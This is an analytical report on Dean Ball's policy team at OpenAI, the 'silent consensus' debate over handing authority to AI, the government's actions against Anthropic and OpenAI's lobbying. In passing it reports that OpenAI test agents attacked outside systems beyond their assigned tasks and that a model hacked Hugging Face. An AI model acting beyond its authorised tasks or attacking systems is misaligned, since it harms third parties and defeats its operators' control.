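The team launched its blog on 20 August with *Introducing Intelligence Age*, an essay by Ball (2026). The blog was originally called AI Futures, but the team renamed it to avoid confusion with the AI Futures Project, a non-profit. Ball wrote that the team's main question was how to restructure a free society to accommodate transformative AI while preserving individual rights and agency. He considers the concentration of power the largest and most serious long-run risk of AI.

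Ball argues that rulers have always needed soldiers and police who obey, officials who run the administration, and people whose work they can tax. Any of these groups can refuse, so even harsh rulers have had to bargain with them. He quotes the philosopher David Hume, who observed that rulers have nothing but opinion to support them. Autonomous machines could replace the soldiers and police, AI could do most of the officials' work, and data centres could produce the wealth that the government taxes. The government would then no longer need most people's cooperation. It could still hold elections, but citizens would have little power to resist if it ignored them.

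Countries that rely on oil revenue are a partial comparison. Their governments depend less on taxpayers, and many political scientists think this has helped autocrats stay in power. Norway remained a democracy after finding a lot of oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions. If the comparison holds, it matters a great deal whether a country builds its safeguards before or after the machines arrive, which is a good reason to work on Ball's question now.

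Ball borrows from the American founders the idea of setting powers against one another, so that no person, company or small group can dominate the rest. He does not want power spread as widely as possible, because any malicious person could then easily harm thousands of others. Most of the essay is about the state. Ball writes that no one company or oligopoly should control the economy or the basic structure of society, but he proposes no specific check on the labs, including his own.

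He lists several principles for the team. People should keep their autonomy in using AI, even if that means somewhat less security and growth, and should be responsible for misusing it. Collective action against a small class of serious risks should be as narrow and modest as possible. The law should help individuals and small organisations where it can, and human institutions should keep the leading role in the world's affairs.

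The most concrete principle is what Ball calls "bounded legibility". If an AI agent drains a stranger's bank account, investigators should be able to trace the action to a responsible person or a human-controlled organisation, but somebody who uses AI to write an anonymous political pamphlet should be able to stay anonymous. These aims are hard to combine because the same agent can do both things. A system that hid the owners of all agents and revealed them only after serious harm would create a new concentration of power, because somebody would have to control it. Ball admits that his principles conflict in places and promises to work out the balance in more detail.

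By 10 November, OpenAI's *Intelligence Age* page listed two more posts, "The eternal complement" of 1 October and "The future of the firm" of 28 October. The second, by two young OpenAI employees, Asirvatham and Mokski, discusses how AI might work below, beside and between people in a company, and whether this will bring more bureaucracy or wider gaps in pay. Ball had raised a similar subject in August, when he predicted that AI would change the structure of companies as much as the railways had. It is unclear whether Asirvatham or Mokski belongs to his team. They describe the blog as a platform for independent voices, so within ten weeks it had become broader than the team's own publication.

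Ball hoped to recruit people from many disciplines and did not require expertise in machine learning or AI policy, but no other member's name is publicly known. He promised papers, videos and podcasts in August. By early December, no policy paper or draft law was known to have come out under the team's name. This looks slow compared with how quickly the AI Action Plan took shape, although at OpenAI he had to build a team first.

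The team's influence on OpenAI's safety rules is even harder to trace, because no public change to them has been credited to Ball or his staff. In July, the month Ball arrived, OpenAI's test agents attacked systems outside the company, a serious challenge to its internal governance. He wrote in August that agents had acted beyond their assigned tasks in ways their operators neither expected nor authorised. It is not publicly known whether his team helped change any procedure afterwards.

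### "The Silent Consensus"

Ball's best-known work since he joined OpenAI began as a lecture at Harvard on 22 October. OpenAI published an adapted version on 18 November (Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*).

Ball began the lecture with an emergency that some people were calling "Black October". AI systems had just found critical weaknesses in some of the internet's core infrastructure, and engineers were hurrying to fix them before attackers could use them. Ball expects the same thing to happen with each new capability that can both help and harm. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he predicted in the lecture that much of the governance of frontier AI would emerge "in a state of crisis". He wanted to use the lecture to ask where all of this was heading.

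According to Ball, most people in the AI industry already have an answer, although they seldom defend it in public. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. AI will become more intelligent and more capable than people.
2. It will therefore be better than people at running companies and governments.
3. Control of these institutions will sooner or later pass to AI.

Ball called this a consensus because people "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good. He said he despised it, and he objected to both the loss of human primacy and the feeling that nobody can prevent it.

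His main evidence against it was the labour market. Ball argued that if someone had described today's AI to a believer five or ten years ago, the believer would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is now. If believers overestimated how quickly AI would displace workers, they may also be wrong about how quickly it will displace decision-makers. In his view, the industry has thought hard about the technology but much less about the institutions that should exist alongside it. He sketched an alternative in which people use AI to extend their own abilities and become "not a transhuman, but a man expanded".

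The labour-market evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people can keep their jobs while losing control of what they do. A bank may employ as many loan officers as before, but if they approve whatever the model recommends, its recommendations determine who gets a loan. Ball had made a very similar point in August, when he warned that people could be on their way to losing power even while they still voted. Low unemployment shows that AI has not yet replaced most workers, but it is weak evidence about who is in charge. It also reflects how fast the change is happening, not where it will end.

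Competition is a more serious problem for Ball. If two companies are equally good, but one is run by human directors who take a 40-hour week over a major decision and the other by AI that takes ten minutes, the second can make 240 decisions while the first makes one. The directors may strongly prefer human control, but they will be tempted to give it up if they are losing customers. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, made a similar point, that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but organisations keep drifting towards giving AI a larger role, whatever their original goals.

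Ball partly conceded the point. If autonomous AI companies began to beat those run by people, he told the audience, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window." So his case depends largely on whether people working with AI can keep up with AI working alone. Chess gives a discouraging example. For some years after computers overtook the world champion, a strong player with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but that advantage has since almost disappeared.

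The law can require companies, unlike chess players, to involve people. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every member of a board of directors to be a natural person. A state could go further and require that people make certain decisions. But a human board can approve everything an AI proposes without reading it, and then the law would be what Ball, borrowing from James Madison, calls a "parchment barrier". Such rules also work only if competitors elsewhere follow them. Protecting human control might therefore take a great deal of collective action, which Ball wants to keep as narrow and modest as possible.

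### Who believes in the consensus?

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) provides some independent support for Ball's description of the industry. The writer Ruxandra Teslo describes meeting someone at a large AI lab who expected a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. The person did not want this but saw no other option once superintelligence existed. Teslo had been in San Francisco for only three weeks and already found such views common.

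*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, with higher support inside the companies. This is one observer's impression, not a survey. It also counts people who want AI to take over, while the consensus Ball describes is mostly among people who think they can't stop it, a group that could be much larger. Ball sounded more cautious when he spoke to Axios, calling the idea "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles" that only some people there consider good.

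But at least some prominent researchers reject the description and do not regard a handover as inevitable. Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who used to work at OpenAI, has disavowed the silent consensus. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, also wants people to stay in control. He hopes to use well-behaved AI systems to monitor the others and to keep dangerous ones too weak to threaten the world, but he does not think the field is currently on course to avoid a handover.

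### The dispute between AI leaders

On 25 November, a week after OpenAI published Ball's essay, Axios reported that some employees at Anthropic believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills linked this to Ball's phrase. Executives at rival companies had already criticised such ideas in public, without naming Anthropic. Altman had said earlier that month that he wanted people to have "agency over the future", and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had rejected a "handover" of society to AI.

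Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, which he said should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Castro (2026) reported his reply for Newsweek in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Amodei also accused rival AI leaders of "vibes-based" positioning, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Mowshowitz thought the reply matched Amodei's earlier public statements, but Williams did not believe Amodei.

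Much of the disagreement is about when delegation becomes a handover. Amodei had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. People who share this view often argue that it makes sense for people to drive less once statistics show that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. That is a reasonable argument about cars, because nearly everyone agrees that crashes are bad and anyone can count them. But people disagree about what a government's budget is for, and a safety record can't settle that disagreement.

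But a society could get from one to the other without deciding to. A city might let AI control its traffic lights, then send out its ambulances, then plan its police patrols and finally draft its budget. Each step could follow a successful trial, and no one would ever ask voters whether AI should run the city. Ball's word "silent" fits this kind of change better than it fits the Anthropic employees in the Axios report, some of whom openly favour a handover.

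The blogger Scott Alexander has defended a handover in principle. As summarized in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026), he argues that if a superintelligence had godlike intelligence and benevolence, people should ask it to arrange the universe as it saw fit. One objection is that nobody could verify such benevolence beforehand, and a mistake might be permanent. Another is that people lose something important when somebody else arranges their lives, however well. Ball's principle that autonomy may be worth some loss of security and growth puts him close to the second objection. He would still have to say how large a loss he would accept, since most people would accept a cure for cancer even if an AI had planned the research.

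Mowshowitz raises the hardest objection for OpenAI to answer. He agrees that a handover is a bad and deeply unpopular plan, but says the companies that oppose it have no better one. The only less bad alternative he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. Even Barak's approach would need a limit on the speed of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one. Ball's lecture has the same gap. He says clearly what he wants to avoid and imagines people with expanded abilities, but he does not explain what would stop a company or a country from doing without those people.

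On 30 November Altman, Brockman and the company gave a partial answer in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They gave human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", and they proposed a starting point for safety standards that labs would share. The theme is very close to Ball's, but he is not a named author, and limiting how capable AI may become is a much larger intervention than the modest collective action he favoured in August. He may have helped with the statement, argued against parts of it or had nothing to do with it.

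Teslo's essay and Altman's remarks came after the Harvard lecture but before Ball's own essay, so Ball did not start the public argument. He gave a vague worry a memorable name, which was also convenient for his employer. Mowshowitz thinks that when Axios wrote of "top AI executives", it was mostly relaying a line that often comes from OpenAI, whose closest rival is Anthropic. Ball was already writing about human control in 2024, so there is little reason to think anyone at OpenAI told him what to say. But because the essay suited OpenAI, it doesn't show whether he would publish something that hurt the company.

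### OpenAI's earlier teams

OpenAI has set up several groups to think about the consequences of very capable AI, and has dissolved at least three of them. In July 2023 it started the Superalignment team, a technical research group led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders resigned. Leike publicly complained that safety had become a lower priority than products.

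The AGI Readiness team had a role closer to that of Ball's team. It advised OpenAI on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can. OpenAI disbanded the team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. Brundage said that it had become hard to publish on all the topics he considered important, and that he wanted to be more independent. Before joining, Ball asked for that freedom in what he publishes outside the company, so he may have learned from Brundage's experience.

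OpenAI founded the third group, Mission Alignment, in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. Achiam had joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017 and worked on methods for making AI systems learn safely. *OpenAI权力洗牌* (徐, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's staff changes, portrays him as a stubborn internal critic. In 2018 he asked Elon Musk whether developing AGI at Tesla would come at the expense of safety, and Musk called him a jackass. Colleagues later gave him a golden donkey trophy and urged him in its inscription never to stop being a jackass for safety.

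The company disbanded Mission Alignment in February 2026 and made Achiam its chief futurist. Unnamed analysts cited by 徐 saw the new title as a promotion in name only. In July, within days of Ball's arrival, posts on X reported that Achiam was leaving. *AI #179 Part 2*, a late-July issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, has a section on Achiam's final message to the company, which supports the reports.

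徐 links the two moves, arguing that a political operator is replacing an idealist because a company that wants to go public treats safety as a cost and policy as a tool. The timing is suggestive, and Ball certainly knows Washington better than Achiam did. But Mission Alignment had already been gone for four months when Ball announced his move, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI hired him to replace Achiam. Ball's essays are also mostly about who will hold power in a world with very capable AI, which is not a lobbyist's usual subject. The more worrying difference is that Achiam had spent years on technical safety research and Ball has not, so Ball's team will have to rely on others at OpenAI to tell it when a model is dangerous.

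These precedents are not encouraging for a team with a broad remit and no product. Superalignment lasted about ten months and Mission Alignment about 17. If Strategic Futures lasted as long as Mission Alignment, it would close in December 2027. Ball has some protection that most of his predecessors lacked. OpenAI could not close his team quietly, because he has a large readership, a book on the way and a fellowship at a Washington think tank.

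## Did hiring Ball strengthen OpenAI's position in Washington?

When OpenAI hired Ball, the federal government had just begun to intervene in the release of new AI models, and a lab that fell out with it could lose a great deal. But OpenAI already had experienced lobbyists, a chief executive with access to the president, and a better relationship with the administration than Anthropic had. No public evidence links Ball to any government decision about OpenAI since he started work on 6 July, and his most visible effect in Washington so far has been to anger several officials.

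### Anthropic and the supply-chain label

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic insisted on keeping two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth wrote that no military contractor could do business with the company.

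Anthropic received the formal designation in two letters on 4 March. The letters relied on different statutes, as Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains. One was Section 3252 of Title 10, which deals with supply-chain risks to the Defense Department, and the other was Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. Anthropic had to fight the first designation in a federal district court in California and the second in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

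The designation was narrower than Hegseth's post. Government lawyers told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies. But some agencies had said they would end their contracts with Anthropic, and the court accepted this as evidence of irreparable harm.

The two courts reached opposite results. On 26 March the California court blocked the Section 3252 designation and the social media orders while the case continued. It found that Congress had written Section 3252 to stop adversaries from sabotaging national-security systems, and that the section probably did not cover an American supplier that had publicly criticised the Pentagon. In August the judge ruled that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). Axios expected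 the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. In the meantime the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems.

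OpenAI benefited from Trump's February order within hours, when Altman announced an agreement to supply the company's models for the Pentagon's classified network. This was almost four months before OpenAI announced Ball's appointment.

### The models the government held back

On Friday 12 June, six days before Ball's announcement, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Lawfare, a legal publication, explains that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

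The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the order most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under this law, Commerce can inform a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can also count as an export, which would explain the order's reach. Commerce had often sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about customers in China, but never one this broad.

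Anthropic said the government was worried about ways to bypass the models' safety controls, but called the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models shared them. It is unclear how the order formally ended, but by November Anthropic had released a successor, Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

On 24 June, less than two weeks after the order, Altman told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the government had asked for this, The Information reported. TechSpot reported that the request followed concerns at the Office of the National Cyber Director and at OSTP, the White House science office where Ball had worked (*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*). About 20 organisations approved by the government got access (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*).

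No law required OpenAI to agree. An executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory federal licensing or clearance of AI models, and a White House official later said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. Ball published an essay on 26 June, the day OpenAI announced the limited release. According to SmarterX, a company that teaches businesses about AI, he wrote that the order's voluntary testing programme had in practice created an involuntary system of approval.

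The delay was short, at 13 days from the announcement of the preview to the general release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026)), and the company did so two days later.

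The government made a request of OpenAI and negotiated briefly, but it gave Anthropic an order with no public explanation. Politics may explain some of the difference, since Anthropic was already in court against the Pentagon. The government may also have had a technical reason for treating Fable and Mythos differently, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing the order.

### What did OpenAI already have in Washington?

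OpenAI's Global Affairs team, under its top lobbyist Chris Lehane, handles most of the company's dealings with politicians. In January 2026 OpenAI hired Ann O'Leary for the new post of vice president of global policy. She had worked in the White House and in Congress and had been chief of staff to California Governor Gavin Newsom, according to Jenner & Block's *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI* (2026). A separate team covers national security. Sasha Baker, a former senior Pentagon official, joined in 2024 to lead that work.

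OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project. It spent $1.76 million in all of 2024. The 2026 figure probably includes the $660,000 OpenAI paid four outside firms over the same period, because companies normally have to count such payments in their own reports. These figures end six days before Ball started work, so they cannot show whether he changed OpenAI's lobbying operation.

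One of the four firms was Mercury Public Affairs, where Susie Wiles was co-chair before she became Trump's chief of staff. In that post, Wiles ran the White House's work on AI for about eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. There is no public evidence that Mercury won OpenAI any favours from her, but the connection shows that OpenAI could already hire people who knew the officials in charge without putting them on staff.

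Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's leaders, and his wife, Anna, also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. They gave another $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate their spending with a candidate. The two gifts total more than 20 times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, although the money was the Brockmans' own.

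Altman had to work for his access to Trump. He gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, but the organisers left him off the stage where Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg sat, according to The Daily Beast. The next day, though, he stood beside Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres. On 17 June 2026, the day Shazeer announced his move, Altman was photographed with Trump at the G7 summit in France (Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).

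OpenAI therefore had little need for another person to give it access to officials. Ball could offer detailed knowledge of how the White House writes AI policy, and he still knew people in government. Michael Kratsios, who brought him into the White House, heads OSTP. The Revolving Door Project also lists several people from the Foundation for American Innovation, Ball's think tank, who took government jobs. One of them, Sophia Brown-Heidenreich, the former director of its AI policy team, became a senior adviser at CAISI, which tested GPT-5.6. It is not publicly known whether she worked on those tests or spoke to Ball about them.

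### Government decisions before and after 6 July

The administration ended its restrictions on GPT-5.6 on Ball's second day in the job. This is the only government decision in the public record that came soon enough after his arrival to suggest a connection. But CAISI must have done most of its testing before he started, and Axios credits the tests and OpenAI's technical staff without mentioning him. He might have made a useful phone call in June, after accepting the job, but there is no sign that he did. His appointment also did not prevent the original request, which came partly from his old office, six days after he announced the appointment.

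Later in July, OpenAI had to explain a more alarming model, which had solved an 80-year-old mathematical problem and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would brief the administration himself. Ball may have helped to prepare the briefing, but if OpenAI had mainly wanted him for his contacts, this was an obvious occasion to use them.

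Much of OpenAI's other work on government policy continued without any visible role for Ball. In September the Global Affairs team hired three people to work on state policy, including Jessica Schumer, a former Obama administration official and the daughter of the Senate Democratic leader. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) describes Lehane's plan as "reverse federalism". The idea is that if California, New York and other large states adopt similar rules, companies will follow them everywhere, creating a national standard without an act of Congress. OpenAI had already influenced the AI transparency laws in California and New York.

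This differs from what Ball has long wanted, a federal law that overrides state rules, although OpenAI lobbies for that as well. The two approaches can be compatible if the federal law copies rules OpenAI has already accepted in the states. They conflict if a large state passes something stricter, because OpenAI would then have helped give the states the leading role. Ball's team could help decide which rules to support, but Lehane's people would still do most of the persuading.

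In early November OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had left his post as Secretary of the Army two months earlier. Carter (2026), in *OpenAI hires ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after Pentagon exit*, reports that his role is new and concerns the use of AI in national security. Driscoll ran the Army and knows its current leaders, so he can probably do more than Ball for OpenAI's relations with the military. The appointment also suggests that OpenAI did not consider its Washington hiring complete when it took on Ball.

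### Did Ball become a liability?

Ball was on bad terms with parts of the administration before he joined OpenAI. In February he had called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic "a psychotic power grab", and he continued to criticize the government in June. *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports his complaint that about 15 people were improvising AI governance. He also warned that moving oversight into the intelligence agencies could give the government control over who may use the best models. In his essay of 26 June, he wrote that nobody he knew in the administration had any experience of frontier AI.

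The administration pushed back against Ball in July. He had predicted on X that it would eventually try to make American companies see Chinese models as a regulatory risk. For example, a bank might avoid a Chinese model for fear of trouble with its regulator, even if no rule banned the model. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, asked whether Ball was arguing for regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to protect itself from competitors. Ball replied that he was predicting the policy, not recommending it.

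Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, then called Ball the AI industry's "supreme village idiot". He objected to Ball's claim that the government's bans on its own staff using Chinese AI already sent a message to regulated companies. He wrote that those bans came from a democratic process. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) warned that the quarrel could lead to wider scrutiny of OpenAI. Michael's hostility could hurt OpenAI because the Pentagon was a customer and had tried to shut out Anthropic.

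By 10 August the New York Post had reported that White House officials thought OpenAI had put its relationship with the government at risk by hiring Ball. Three officials told the paper that he had exaggerated his part in the AI Action Plan and that colleagues regularly ignored his ideas, according to SmarterX. They described him as a junior to mid-level analyst. Ball has given a detailed account of how he drafted the plan, and the officials were anonymous and angry with him, so their version deserves some caution. But people in the White House wanted to damage him, and that may matter more to OpenAI than his exact role in the plan.

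OpenAI answered that Ball's job was research, not lobbying. Paul Roetzer, who runs SmarterX, expected the administration to keep up the pressure and doubted that the arrangement would last. He suggested watching for a quiet exit or a softer tone in Ball's newsletter. Ball was still at OpenAI in November, when the company published his essay on human control of AI. The essay criticises the AI industry's beliefs more than the administration's decisions. That focus might reflect pressure, but Ball had also written about the subject for years.

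The quarrel has done OpenAI no publicly known harm. Newsquawk's *White House officials warn that OpenAI is risking its relationship* noted that the officials had announced no formal action, but said a penalty might appear later in purchasing decisions. Such a penalty would be hard to detect, because the Pentagon could give ordinary reasons for choosing another supplier, and outsiders would not know whether Ball had been a factor.

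OpenAI also had disagreements with the administration that did not depend on Ball. Two weeks before he announced his move, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (Farrell, 2026) reported one of them. On balance, Ball probably made OpenAI's relations with this administration slightly worse. He could still help the company with members of Congress who distrust the White House, or with the next administration, especially if they value his willingness to criticise his former colleagues.

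### What may a former official do for a new employer?

The main federal law on former officials is Section 207 of Title 18, a criminal statute. It limits what some former officials may say to the government on behalf of others, but it does not stop anyone from taking a job. The limits depend on what the official worked on and how senior they were.

A permanent ban bars former officials of any rank from trying to influence the executive branch or the courts, on behalf of someone else, about a particular matter they worked on personally and substantially in government. It covers only matters that involved specific parties at the time, such as a contract, a lawsuit or a licence application. A related two-year ban covers such matters if they fell under the person's official responsibility during their last year in government, even if the person never worked on them.

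Neither ban does much to restrict Ball. The AI Action Plan set policy for a whole industry, so it did not involve specific parties, and neither did the executive orders he helped to draft. If OpenAI applied to take part in the programme for exporting American AI that he worked on, the application would involve a specific party, but he could speak to officials about it because it did not exist when he was in government. If he had worked on an individual contract between the government and OpenAI, he could never lobby officials about that contract. No public source links him to one, but he held several advisory roles outside the White House, including at the National Science Foundation, and the details of what he handled in them are not public.

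Senior officials also face a one-year cooling-off period, during which they may not try to influence their old department or agency on any official matter. Officials count as senior if they held certain posts listed in the law or if their basic pay, excluding any supplement for an expensive city, reached a threshold that was about $195,000 in 2025. Ball was a "senior policy adviser", but that title does not determine whether he was senior under the law, and his pay is not publicly known.

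If Ball counted as senior, the ban would have run until about 11 August 2026 and covered his first five weeks at OpenAI. It would have applied to the whole Executive Office of the President, including OSTP and the National Cyber Director, so he could not have asked either office to end the restrictions on GPT-5.6. He could still have called CAISI, which is in the Commerce Department. Driscoll's case is simpler. The Secretary of the Army is on the list of senior posts, so he may not lobby his old department for a year.

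The law leaves Ball a lot of room to influence policy. It generally allows a former official to advise colleagues behind the scenes, so he could tell Lehane's team which office is likely to object to a proposal and how to answer the objection. The bans on former executive-branch officials also do not cover contact with Congress, and Ball's job includes proposals for legislation. Even if he talks to officials himself, he may not have to register as a lobbyist, because the legal definition excludes anyone who spends less than a fifth of their working time for an employer on lobbying over a three-month period.

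A president can set stricter rules. Joe Biden ordered his appointees to sign an ethics pledge that extended some of these limits, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025, three months before Ball joined OSTP.

### The revolving-door criticism

In a profile published on 5 August, the Revolving Door Project criticized Ball for drafting a plan and executive orders that served the AI industry, then joining one of the companies that stood to gain a year later. He also shares OpenAI's positions on state AI laws. The profile directs readers to a series called "AI Villains" but does not accuse him of breaking any law.

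One worry is that an official may go easy on an industry in the hope of getting a job there later. The known facts offer little support for this in Ball's case. He held most of these views before he entered government, he returned to a think tank when he left, and he says he began to think about joining a lab only a few months before June 2026. He also publicly defended OpenAI's rival Anthropic against the Pentagon in February and March.

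The other worry is that a company can buy an advantage by hiring someone with inside knowledge of government. This applies to Ball even if he is sincere. While working on the plan, he learned which agencies object to what, and he designed the process for getting their approval. Taxpayers paid for him to learn this, and now one company has his help. A rival could hire another former official, but a small charity that wants stricter rules probably could not afford one.

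The White House officials who attacked Ball made almost the opposite claim, that he was junior and his colleagues ignored him. If they were right, he had less to offer OpenAI, which gives the Revolving Door Project less reason to worry but also means OpenAI gained less by hiring him. Those who think he was powerful and those who think he was irrelevant both have reasons to promote their view, and the truth is probably somewhere in between.

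As far as is known, Ball, Kwon and the Foundation for American Innovation have not publicly responded to the profile. They commented on the move on 18 June, seven weeks earlier, but none of them discussed a conflict of interest. Ball told Axios that the job was "an opportunity to shape that still-nascent institution", meaning the frontier lab. Kwon said that Ball had thought seriously about risk and governance. Graves and Bodach, who run the foundation, called the appointment good news for American leadership in AI.

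OpenAI's statement that Ball does research and not lobbying comes closest to an answer, but it addresses only part of the problem, because a researcher can draft a bill that a lobbyist then takes to Congress. Similarly, if the foundation where Ball remains a fellow supports a federal law that OpenAI wants, readers should know that he works for the company. Both sides announced the arrangement openly, which helps. Publishing a list of his meetings with officials would help more, and OpenAI could do that without revealing anything about its models.

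### How much are political connections worth?

Economists have tried to measure whether former officials are valuable for their expertise or their connections. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen used lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008 to study lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress. They measured how a lobbyist's revenue changed when that member left office. The lobbyist loses the value of the connection but keeps the same experience and knowledge of procedure, so a sudden fall in revenue is a good measure of what clients had been paying for the connection.

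Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost an average of 24% of their revenue, or roughly $180,000 a year, when that senator left office. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been more senior or had sat on more powerful committees. The study measured what clients paid, so it cannot show whether they got the policies they wanted. The lobbyists also kept about three-quarters of their revenue after losing the connection, which suggests that expertise and other contacts matter as well.

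Ball resembles a lobbyist who has lost some of his connections. Kratsios still runs OSTP, but Sacks has attacked him in public, and Wiles, who used to coordinate AI policy, is no longer chief of staff. If the study's findings apply to him, Ball could still be worth most of what OpenAI expected, provided it hired him mainly for his knowledge. The comparison is loose because he does not work for a range of clients and OpenAI has not disclosed his pay.

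In *The Value of the Revolving Door* (2014), Luechinger and Moser collected the corporate ties of all Senate-confirmed appointees to the Defense Department under six administrations. They then measured the companies' abnormal returns, the part of a change in share price that the market does not explain. If a company's shares usually move in line with the market but rise 1.5% on a day when the market rises 1%, the abnormal return is 0.5%.

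Luechinger and Moser found that a company's shares had positive abnormal returns when someone with ties to the company received a Defense Department post, and when the company hired a former department official. The effect of government appointments was larger for top posts and for news that investors had not expected. To check that the gains were not a coincidence, the researchers ran the same test on close competitors and on other dates, and found no effect. Investors evidently valued the connections, but their expectation of higher profits does not prove that any company received a favour.

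The study applies much better to Driscoll than to Ball. Driscoll held a top Pentagon post that required Senate confirmation, and the department buys OpenAI's products. Ball's job needed no confirmation, and he spent four months in an office with almost no budget. OpenAI was not publicly traded when it hired them, so there was no market reaction to measure.

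## Did the hires help OpenAI's path to the stock market?

Nothing in the public record suggests that Shazeer or Ball brought OpenAI's listing any closer. Eight days after Shazeer's announcement, the company was reportedly leaning towards waiting until 2027, and by December it was planning to list in the first half of that year. The reported reasons for the delay are price, cash and safety. The prospect of a listing made OpenAI's shares attractive to recruits, so it may have helped the company hire Shazeer and Ball.

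### The timetable after June

By 10 June, two days after OpenAI disclosed its draft S-1, Altman had told employees to expect an IPO "within the next year", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026). That would include a listing in May 2027, though many people took it to mean 2026. He said it a week before Shazeer's announcement, so the hires did not cause OpenAI to leave the date open.

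The New York Times reported on 25 June that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027 and that Altman refused to list at a valuation below $1 trillion. That was about 17% higher than the valuation at which investors had bought shares in the spring. Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investment group with a large stake in OpenAI, fell sharply.

On 19 August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner (PYMNTS, *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027*, 2026). Dina (2026) explains in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that the earlier date depended on growth holding up. When Friar spoke, Anthropic had already overtaken OpenAI on revenue and OpenAI's losses were widening.

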